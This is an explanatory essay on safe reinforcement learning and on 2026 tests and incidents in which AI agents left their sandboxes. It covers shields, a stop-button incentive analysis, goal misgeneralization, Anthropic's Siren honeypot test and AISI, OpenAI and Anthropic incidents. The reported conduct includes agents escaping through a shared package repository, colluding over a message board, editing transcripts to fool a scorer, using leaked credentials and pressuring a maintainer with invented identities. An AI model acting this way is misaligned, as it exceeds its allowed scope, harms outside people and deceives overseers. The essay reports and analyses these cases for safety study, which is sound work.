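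Like the proofs about boundaries, the shield's guarantee holds for any learning agent, but only while the real environment behaves as the model allows. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. By design, the method counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, since no shield could be designed to handle behaviour that its model rules out. The shield's guarantee depends on this assumption about the environment, just as a software boundary's guarantee depends on effect exclusivity.

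In tests with grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest, shielded agents never broke the safety rule. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer also has to decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The training algorithm can punish the attempt, or it can credit the attempt with the reward that followed from keeping the valve closed. If it credits the attempt, the agent may learn that trying to open the valve is a good action, because nothing bad ever follows. Punishment discourages the attempt, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

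### Taking the shield away

Later researchers tested what happens without the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where the agent can't see everything that matters, such as the position of a robot it must avoid. The shield keeps a list of every state that fits the observations and actions so far. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe in all the states that would then be possible. If a rule only forbids certain states, the safety guarantee requires a model that includes every change that can really happen, but doesn't need their probabilities.

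They trained agents for 5,000 episodes on six grid problems, using a basic policy-gradient method and implementing the shield as an action mask. Some agents kept the shield throughout. Others lost it suddenly after 1,000 episodes, or gradually, with the shield acting on a shrinking share of the agent's choices. All of them went on learning after the shield had gone. An agent could break the safety rule at most once per episode, and the average numbers of violations were:

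| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations after learning as agents that never had a shield. This fits the mask example, because training under the shield never adjusted the scores of forbidden actions based on their results. Gradual removal led to far fewer violations. The paper's abstract describes agents as remaining safe once the shield is off, which slightly overstates the result, since they still averaged five violations.

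Agents that lost their shield suddenly did worse than those that lost it gradually, even though they had many more failures to learn from. Experiencing forbidden actions and learning from them therefore doesn't alone explain why gradual removal works better. Carr and colleagues suggest that the agents that lost their shield suddenly had come to rely on it. Another possibility is that most episodes still end in success under gradual removal, so the occasional failure gives a clearer signal. These results don't establish which explanation is correct.

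Gradual removal also requires the agent to commit some real violations, which is acceptable in a grid world but not on a company's network. The 2026 work on distilling safety filters avoids this by using invented dangerous situations.

### Human and learned blockers

When nobody can write down a model of the environment, a person can block dangerous actions instead. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person spend four hours watching an agent learn Atari games and blocking any action the researchers had defined as catastrophic. They then trained a second network to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

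A blocker prevented all the catastrophes when they were simple to recognise, without affecting the agent's learning. An agent with no blocker kept causing catastrophes because of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would take an infeasible amount of human labour.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) recount in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that an agent in this work also learned to produce inputs that defeated the learned blocker. A fixed rule such as a host allowlist isn't vulnerable in this way, but a classifier that judges each action might be, if developers train an agent against it for long enough.

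### When agents learn to avoid the block

Langlois and Everitt ask which training methods lead an agent to work around restrictions on its actions. They extend the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, this probability equals π(a | s). A mask, a shield, a human supervisor and a damaged motor each give a different P_A.

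Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for walking to the end of a corridor. A supervisor with a stop button halts it half the time, in which case it earns nothing. Before entering, the robot can disable the button for a penalty of 1.

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two classic methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

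- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually carried out next

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, which the example sets to 1, so later rewards count in full. Q-learning values the corridor by its best action, walking on, which earns 10 whenever the robot gets to do it. Entering at once is then worth 10 and disabling the button first is worth 9, so the robot leaves the button alone. Sarsa averages over what happens in the corridor, so entering at once is worth only 5. Disabling the button first is still worth 9, so the robot learns to disable it.

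Langlois and Everitt prove that the policy satisfying Q-learning's objective is the best policy for an environment with no interference. The agent therefore has no incentive to avoid or disable the interference. Methods that directly search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, do create that incentive. Such an agent may steer towards situations with less supervision, or its policy may change to look harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

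This work generalises a 2016 result on safe interruptibility by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. They studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. They showed that Q-learning ignores these interruptions but Sarsa does not, and described a modified "Safe Sarsa" that does. Other researchers later saw the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments, and explained it by saying that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns about the best one. Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation is wrong. Sarsa also ignores interference if its target uses the action its policy would have chosen next instead of the action carried out, even though it still learns about its own policy.

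An agent that is indifferent to a block has not learned the reason for it. In the corridor, the Q-learning robot doesn't touch the button, but if the button breaks, it walks to the end every time. If the supervisor was stopping it because the far end was dangerous, the robot has learned nothing about the danger. A coding agent with the same property would not tamper with a firewall, but it would use a working connection whenever that helped its score.

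The results for Q-learning also assume that the agent sometimes tries each action. Chen (2023) explains in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* that if a supervisor always blocks an action in some state, the agent's estimate for that action may never reach the correct value. If the supervisor halted the robot every time, the estimate for walking on would stay at its initial value.

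Chen solves this by making the block depend on how the agent arrived. If a robot may not turn right twice in a row, for example, it can still turn right anywhere, as long as its previous move was something else. A sandbox firewall blocks the agent on every visit, so safe interruptibility applies more to occasional human interruptions than to a permanent boundary.

### Values for actions the agent never tried

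*Safe-Support Q-Learning* applies Q-learning to agents that never enter an unsafe state during training. One of its tests uses FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a 16-square grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Because no agent tried an unsafe move, the estimated values of those moves stayed at zero.

Leaving an untried action's value at zero is fairly harmless in FrozenLake because no reward there is negative. In a task with a reward of -1 for every step, that zero would be higher than the value of any action the agent had tried. Ordinary Q-learning on the same safe experience made a related error by overestimating the values of squares near the holes.

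The paper's remedy keeps the agent close to a trusted behaviour policy b, which the designer writes by hand or fits to safe records. Like a KL penalty, it reweights b, multiplying each action's probability by exp(Q(s, a)/λ) before normalising. The method mixes a small amount of random choice into b, so no action has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the actions have the values 2, 1 and 1.5 from the mask example, λ is 1, and b gives the untried action a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The agent then picks the untried action about 0.9% of the time, instead of 31%.

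In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the method usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with the same score. It did poorly when actions were continuous and a network had to learn b from safe records, and the agents became too cautious to do the task well. The protection comes from b rather than from anything the agent learned about danger, so it works in a new situation only if b is reliable there. In FrozenLake and CartPole, b is unusually easy to write because the tasks are simple and experts already know good policies for them.

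### Penalties in a cleaning gridworld

Developers can also let the agent try the unwanted action during training and penalise the agent for it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The agent can vacuum up the dirt and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the count is the same whether the agent cleans up the dirt or hides it.

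An agent trained on the sensor's reading learned to cover dirt twice and delivered none to the bin. A second agent received a penalty for covering dirt or for carrying some when the episode ended. It reached the same final reading of 23 squares, but never used the rug and delivered two of the four units of dirt.

The penalty alone was probably not enough to produce this result. Half of every training batch for the second agent came from recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those examples, and the agent's real cleaning fell back towards that of the first agent. Osei also ran everything on one fixed layout and makes no claim about others.

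Osei proves that the sensor's total gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the penalised events. The second agent's gain of 3 came from two units delivered and one penalised event, so it still ended the episode carrying one undelivered unit. Osei reports a gain of 2 for the first agent, which is puzzling because both agents apparently started from the same layout and ended with the same reading, so their gains should be equal.

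If the identity holds, a hard limit of K penalised events would guarantee that the dirt delivered is at least the sensor's gain minus K. Osei suggests enforcing such a limit by ending the episode or masking the actions, but has not tested this. With a mask, the guarantee would end when someone removed it, which is the original problem again.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

The agents that lost their masks in μRTS mostly became clumsy, but an agent can also stay skilful in a new situation and pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar stress that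 the agent had received correct feedback throughout training, so the failure did not come from a badly chosen reward.

A variant of the earlier two-weight model shows how this can happen. Let the score for moving right be

*y = w₁c + w₂e,*

where c is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and e gives the same information about the end of the level. In training, c and e are both always 1, and the correct score is 1. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount. Training fixes their sum at 1 but never changes the difference between them.

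If the weights on the coin and the end of the level start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. When the coin is to the left and the end of the level is to the right, the score is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, and the agent moves right, away from the coin. If the starting weights were swapped, the score would be −0.2 and the agent would go for the coin. Adding training levels with the coin to the left and a correct score of −1 would set the weights to 1 and 0. In a real network, the outcome probably also depends on which cue is easier to detect.

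Training in a closed sandbox likewise can't distinguish an agent that learned "finish the task" from one that learned "finish the task without leaving the sandbox". The CoinRun results suggest that if the sandbox fails, an agent that learned the first goal may keep working efficiently, with more tools available, rather than appear confused.

### From small agents to language models

Developers rarely mask the actions of a language-model agent. The agent writes a command as text, and the sandbox runs or blocks it, so an agent may make many failed network requests during training. Training can make these requests rarer because they waste time, but the agent learns only that they don't work. If a request succeeds after release, the agent no longer has that reason to avoid the network.

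Language-model agents are closer to the setting of Langlois and Everitt than to that of Huang and Ontañón, because training usually judges a whole attempt, including any refused actions, by its final score. This is more like a direct search for the highest total reward, which gives agents an incentive to get around blocks, than like Q-learning. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because Langlois and Everitt's proofs concern idealised objectives with finite sets of states.

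The masked action's score of 1.5 was arbitrary, but a pretrained language model already has tendencies about what to do with a working connection or a password it finds. A model that has learned to respect people's privacy in conversation might also respect it on a stranger's server, or it might carry over a habit of trying every available route until the tests pass. An agent that has only seen one grid has no comparable experience, so its behaviour can't show which tendency would prevail.

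Small experiments are most useful for identifying causes, because the researcher knows what training contained and can change one part at a time. This let Carr and colleagues compare sudden and gradual removal of the same shield. But their violation rates depend on the six grids they used and on networks that began with no knowledge. To learn how often a particular language model misuses an open path, developers have to test that model with a path left open.

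## Tests that leave a sandbox open on purpose

Anthropic published a test of this kind, called Siren, on 24 November 2026. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something outside that would help. This is a *honeypot test*, named after the decoys that security teams set for hackers. A second sandbox with no internet connection surrounds the weakened one, so an agent that gets out can't do any real damage.

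### Capability and propensity

A honeypot test measures *propensity*, which is how readily an agent leaves its sandbox when nobody has asked it to. To measure *capability*, which is whether the agent can get out at all, researchers tell it to try. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced a capability test called SandboxEscapeBench. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that the leading models often escaped sandboxes with common misconfigurations, though none solved the hardest scenarios.

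An agent's ability to leave a sandbox doesn't determine whether it will try. In the earlier formula for expected misuses, N × p × m, capability mostly affects p, the chance that a run reaches an open path, and propensity determines m, the chance that the agent misuses it. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Kaviani told Wired that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws and that the question will become whether they resist the temptation. If she is right, developers can't count on keeping p low by fixing flaws, and m matters more.

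### How Siren works

O'Rahilly and Kaviani built 26 sandboxes using five common kinds of isolation, from light process separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a misconfiguration or a publicly known vulnerability. They chose flaws that are easy to find so that the results would depend more on the agent's choice than on its skill. The tasks are ordinary maintenance and software work, and some are impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. The honeypot is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service.

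Each scenario also contains text that makes the honeypot more attractive. This text may include a deadline, encouragement to search thoroughly or a warning about the consequences of failure, but never permission to leave the sandbox. Infobae reports that Anthropic used Claude to write and test these texts, and that AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or that authorised an exit. The combinations produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Six Claude models ran them without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

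Suppose the billing agent has to restart a service, and the password is in a folder on the host machine, outside the sandbox. Siren would record three things about such a run:

- whether the agent looked at, or tried to access, anything outside the sandbox
- whether it used the honeypot, here by entering the password
- whether it used the honeypot in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani call *misaligned use*

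Listing the contents of the host's folder would count only towards the first measure. Entering the password would count towards the second, and also towards the third unless the task could reasonably be read as allowing it.

### What the models did

The four most recent models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, both older models.

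Several news outlets confused the two measures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren*, for instance, gives 0.6–1.6% as the rate at which the 5.5 models left the sandbox, which is less than a tenth of the actual rate. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, warns against this mistake.

The difference between the measures matters because looking outside the sandbox is often ambiguous. An agent that lists a folder may be checking how its environment works and may not realise that the folder is off limits. But an agent can also come across a password by looking, and reading some files is itself harmful, as when customer records end up in the agent's logs. For an operator with sensitive data on the host machine, the 21–32% figure may be more important.

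Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misaligned use, in which the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, convinced that its task allowed this. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was putting its task ahead of security. The behavior resembles that of the CoinRun agent, which competently pursued the wrong goal.

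The prompt's wording had a large effect on how often models looked outside. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that removing the deadlines and the warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. At least three of those five must be recent models, which originally reached outside in at most 32% of scenarios. If the same starting rates apply, the rate for those three fell below 10%.

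Recent models seem to reach outside the sandbox mostly because they interpret broad instructions too broadly, and less because of pressure to finish the job. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but less so about deployment, because users do tell agents to search everywhere and to do whatever it takes, usually without thinking about where the sandbox ends.

### Stating the rules

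O'Rahilly and Kaviani's easiest remedy was to describe the sandbox in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and add six rules. The rules forbid the agent to read the host's files outside its workspace, use credentials unrelated to the task, or send data to destinations the operator has not approved. The agent must also stop and say so if the task needs access it lacks. With this text in place, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. The recent models did so in at most about 2% of scenarios, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

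These figures also suggest that the recent models reach outside less often than Mythos 5 did and are much less likely to misuse what they find. A cut of at least 68% left Mythos 5 reaching outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, so it must originally have done so in roughly three-quarters or more. It therefore went on to misaligned use in about a quarter to a third of the scenarios where it reached outside, compared with between 2% and 8% for the recent models.

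The rules may work by making an unfamiliar situation more like a familiar one. A model may never have been trained on how to respond to a particular gap, but it has been trained extensively to follow explicit instructions. This would explain why a few sentences have such a large effect on models that already follow instructions well.

However, the size of the effect may not carry over to other gaps. The three prohibitions that the press accounts list closely match Siren's three types of honeypot, namely files, credentials and a route to an outside service. An operator has to write rules for a real sandbox without knowing what will be on the other side of the gap.

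### A way to report the flaw

An agent whose task is impossible inside the sandbox can either give up or use the gap. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave the models a third option, a tool for reporting the flaw to the people who run the sandbox. This lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool showed the agent whether another model had already reported the same flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios.

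Unlike a rule, a report also helps with the next run, because the operator can close the gap. In the earlier formula, it lowers p as well as m. The benefit depends on someone reading the reports, which is uncertain given how people treat permission prompts.

The researchers also replayed the episodes of misuse through auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check on actions. It blocked the first command aimed at the honeypot in 96–100% of cases. Clubic notes that this figure is probably too high, because the researchers had tuned the check on the same episodes, and that the replay covered only shell commands.

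With the prompt rules, the reporting tools and auto mode together, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. For two of the models, the completion rate on tasks that could be done inside the sandbox also fell by about nine percentage points. That is a considerable loss for an operator whose sandbox has no gap, and operators can't tell in advance whether their sandbox has one.

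Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clearly stated rules do more than any sandbox to contain an agent, because every sandbox in it was broken on purpose and there was no intact one for comparison. Anthropic's position, as Clubic reports it, is that operators must still configure and patch the sandbox properly, since the other measures only make an escape less likely. The company's documentation for managed agents goes further and states that model behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

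### Why the newer models did better

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained its newer models not to cross boundaries, both through supervised learning from examples of good behaviour and in some of its reinforcement learning environments. O'Rahilly told Wired that this training could be a main reason for the improvement.

The researchers found that boundary training was not enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result. The model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning, but they could not fully explain why.

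The results don't fit very well with another explanation, suggested by ETV Bharat, that smarter models are less likely to fall for the trap because they think the choice through first. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, was in the same low range as larger related models, while the far more capable Mythos 5 had the worst rate of all. Reasoning about the choice may help, but only if the model has learned to give the boundary some weight.

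Once a developer trains a model on scenarios with an open path, a test that resembles them measures how well the model learned from that training, and gives weaker evidence about gaps of a different kind. Faisal describes a second evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, while Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in a little over 3% of scenarios and Sonnet 5.5 in about 5%. So the improvement extends beyond Siren's own scenarios. But the second evaluation also tested sandbox escape, and the boundary training could have covered both.

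### Suspicion of being tested

A model might also behave well because it guesses that it is being tested. Sonnet 5.5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in 67% of scenarios. The four recent models did so in 43–67% and the two older ones in 29% and 36%, so the models that behaved better also raised it more often. O'Rahilly and Kaviani can't tell whether suspecting a test made the models more careful or the same training produced both.

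Based on the published figures, open suspicion cannot explain most of the difference in misuse rates between Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5. Sonnet 5.5's overall rate was at most 1.6%. Even if all of its misuse happened in the 33% of scenarios where it expressed no suspicion, its rate in those scenarios would be at most 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or about 4.8%. Mythos 5's overall rate was 25.8%, and if suspicion makes a model more careful, its rate without suspicion must have been higher still.

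This calculation has two weaknesses. A model can behave as if it were being tested without saying so in its reasoning. The scenarios that raised no suspicion may also have been less tempting, so Sonnet 5.5's behavior in them doesn't show what it would have done in the others if it had believed they were real.

O'Rahilly said other experiments at Anthropic unexpectedly found that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real, the Russian site ixbt reports in *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). A model that believes the stolen password is a prop may see no harm in using it. In that case, Siren would overstate how often the model misuses real passwords.

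Testers could try to make their sandboxes indistinguishable from real ones, but this is difficult. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which an OpenClaw agent worked inside a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

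### Agents with open internet access

A Siren agent has to leave its sandbox to reach the honeypot, but in tests that AISI ran in July 2026, agents could reach real people from inside the sandbox because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. They could therefore cause harm through permitted actions.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its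 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

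AISI identifies several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope, a situation similar to Siren's impossible tasks. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Siren suggests that such an instruction would have helped but might not have been enough, since even when given the rules, Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

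The 21% rate in the AISI test (nine of 43 runs) and Mythos 5's 25.8% in Siren measure different things, so their similarity is probably a coincidence. The AISI runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's decision could therefore add several runs to the count.

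AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it describes its evidence so far as mixed. Some agents may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. That would help explain their behaviour, but the behaviour would be just as dangerous because the maintainer was real.

### What the rates estimate

Anthropic states that Siren's rates are not estimates of how often agents misuse gaps in real use. The deliberately tempting scenarios, the easy gap in every sandbox, and the disabled product safeguards probably raise the rates above those in ordinary work. The models' suspicion and any resemblance between the test and the training scenarios may lower them. Nobody knows which effects are larger, so the 1.6% figure cannot be converted into a real-world rate.

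The results also look more precise than they are, because the 1,700 scenarios use only 26 distinct sandboxes. If each scenario ran once, the recent models' misuse rates correspond to roughly 10 to 27 scenarios. Each sandbox has about 65 scenarios, so a single sandbox could account for all of the misuse. Even if all the scenarios were independent, a result of zero misuses would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.2%, and the shared sandboxes make the uncertainty larger.

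Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six ran the same scenarios. The fall from 25.8% to 1.6% or less is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that training can change what a model does when it finds a way out.

The harder problem is which gaps the test includes. Let m(g) be the chance that a model misuses gap g, q(g) the share of test scenarios with that gap, and r(g) its share among the gaps that agents meet in deployment. Then

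*rate in the test = Σ q(g) m(g), and rate in deployment = Σ r(g) m(g).*

If testers knew r, they could reweight their results to match it. But q(g) is zero for any gap that isn't in the test, so reweighting can't recover m(g) for that gap, just as reweighting the training data couldn't determine the second weight in the two-weight model. Suppose a model misuses 1% of the gaps that testers have thought of and 20% of the others. If testers haven't thought of one in ten of the gaps in deployment, the real rate is 2.9%, although the test gives 1%.

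The 20% is invented, and the true figure could be below 1%. A model that has learned a general respect for boundaries could get the same test score as one that has learned to avoid a few familiar traps, though only the first would behave well at both kinds of gap. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by testing on kinds of sandbox that they kept out of training, but they still have to think of each gap before they can build it. They could include a flaw like the one OpenAI's agents found in a package proxy in July 2026 only after a person or an agent had discovered it.

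## What happened when agents reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a gap nobody had planned for and used it to break into another company. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent had to use the vulnerability it was given to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the most its models could do.

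The agents had no direct internet access, but their sandboxes shared a repository of installable software packages. Containment therefore depended on the repository only supplying packages, which is a case of effect exclusivity. The agents also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 dataset-server workers in the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own test until 20 July.

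Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

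The agents did not decide independently, so it would be a mistake to read 700 out of 1,200 as a misuse rate of 58%. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Agents that arrived during the attack found working tools that many others were already using.

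The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined anyway because they expected the board's research to be useful to everyone on it, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own task so that others could learn from the result, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit spread to channels it had never approved.

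### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The usual explanation is that the agents were looking for the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents hoped to learn how an automatic scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks. They held back from relying on this method because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the flags would have passed.

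Wanting to understand the scorer explains the agents' behavior better than wanting the answers, since an agent that already has the flag has little use for an answer key. But with hundreds of agents involved, both motives were probably present. On 8 July some agents posted requests for material about their test tasks, and others later downloaded private files from a different cybersecurity benchmark. Wijk and colleagues claim only that understanding the scorer seems to have mattered more.

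Developers can keep an answer key out of reach of agents that look for it, but an agent trying to find out how it will be graded has a reason to explore anything connected with the grading, including its own records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose recorded version differed from what ran, although every example that Wijk and colleagues found was a small trial. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human reader.

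Most of this activity came from agents with tasks they probably could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. Siren's impossible tasks had put models under the same kind of pressure, but Siren's agents each worked alone.

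### What training had already rewarded

Nobody had trained these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that its models usually train in settings where agents cooperate only through the official tool, and that the message board took them outside that distribution. OpenAI's own timeline makes this a less clear case of off-support behaviour than that explanation suggests.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that its sandbox blocked. It tried to reach them through the package repository and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file deliberately left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the repository to get onto the internet. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training during this period.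 Its training at least partly covered both the route to the internet and the exchange of notes between agents.

Training had also rewarded the general approach. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time stamp on a local copy of a social media site, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. Improvised communication between agents did not become more common overall, but more serious cases, such as passing data that OpenAI had not meant them to share, rose sharply.

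The flaw, the victim and the scale of the attack were new in July, but the agents had practised searching for ways around obstacles and had been rewarded for it. This is much closer to Watanabe's picture of a transferable skill than to an agent that finds a way out for the first time and has to guess what to do. A developer who assumed that the sandbox had been closed throughout training would have misjudged which situations the training covered.

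*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the warnings that OpenAI missed. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository to communicate, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the repository had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents found another way through the next day.

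Agents have also reached outside systems during training. An agent that Alibaba was training opened outside connections. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. If such an attempt helps the agent's score and nobody discards it before the next training update, the developer trains the agent to do it again.

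### Claude in a test that was not sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of them. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

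All three took place in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude had to find a flag on a fictional company's machines and was told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The simplest assumption in containment, that someone has closed the network, was therefore false, and the agents didn't have to break out of anything.

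Each model ended up attacking real systems for a different reason:

- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.
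- Claude Mythos 5 planned to plant malicious code in a package that the fictional company's staff would install, and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the code before PyPI removed the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it leaked to enter that company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for a replacement and broke into unrelated organisations' systems. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

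Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the registry was real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably assume that what they found was part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

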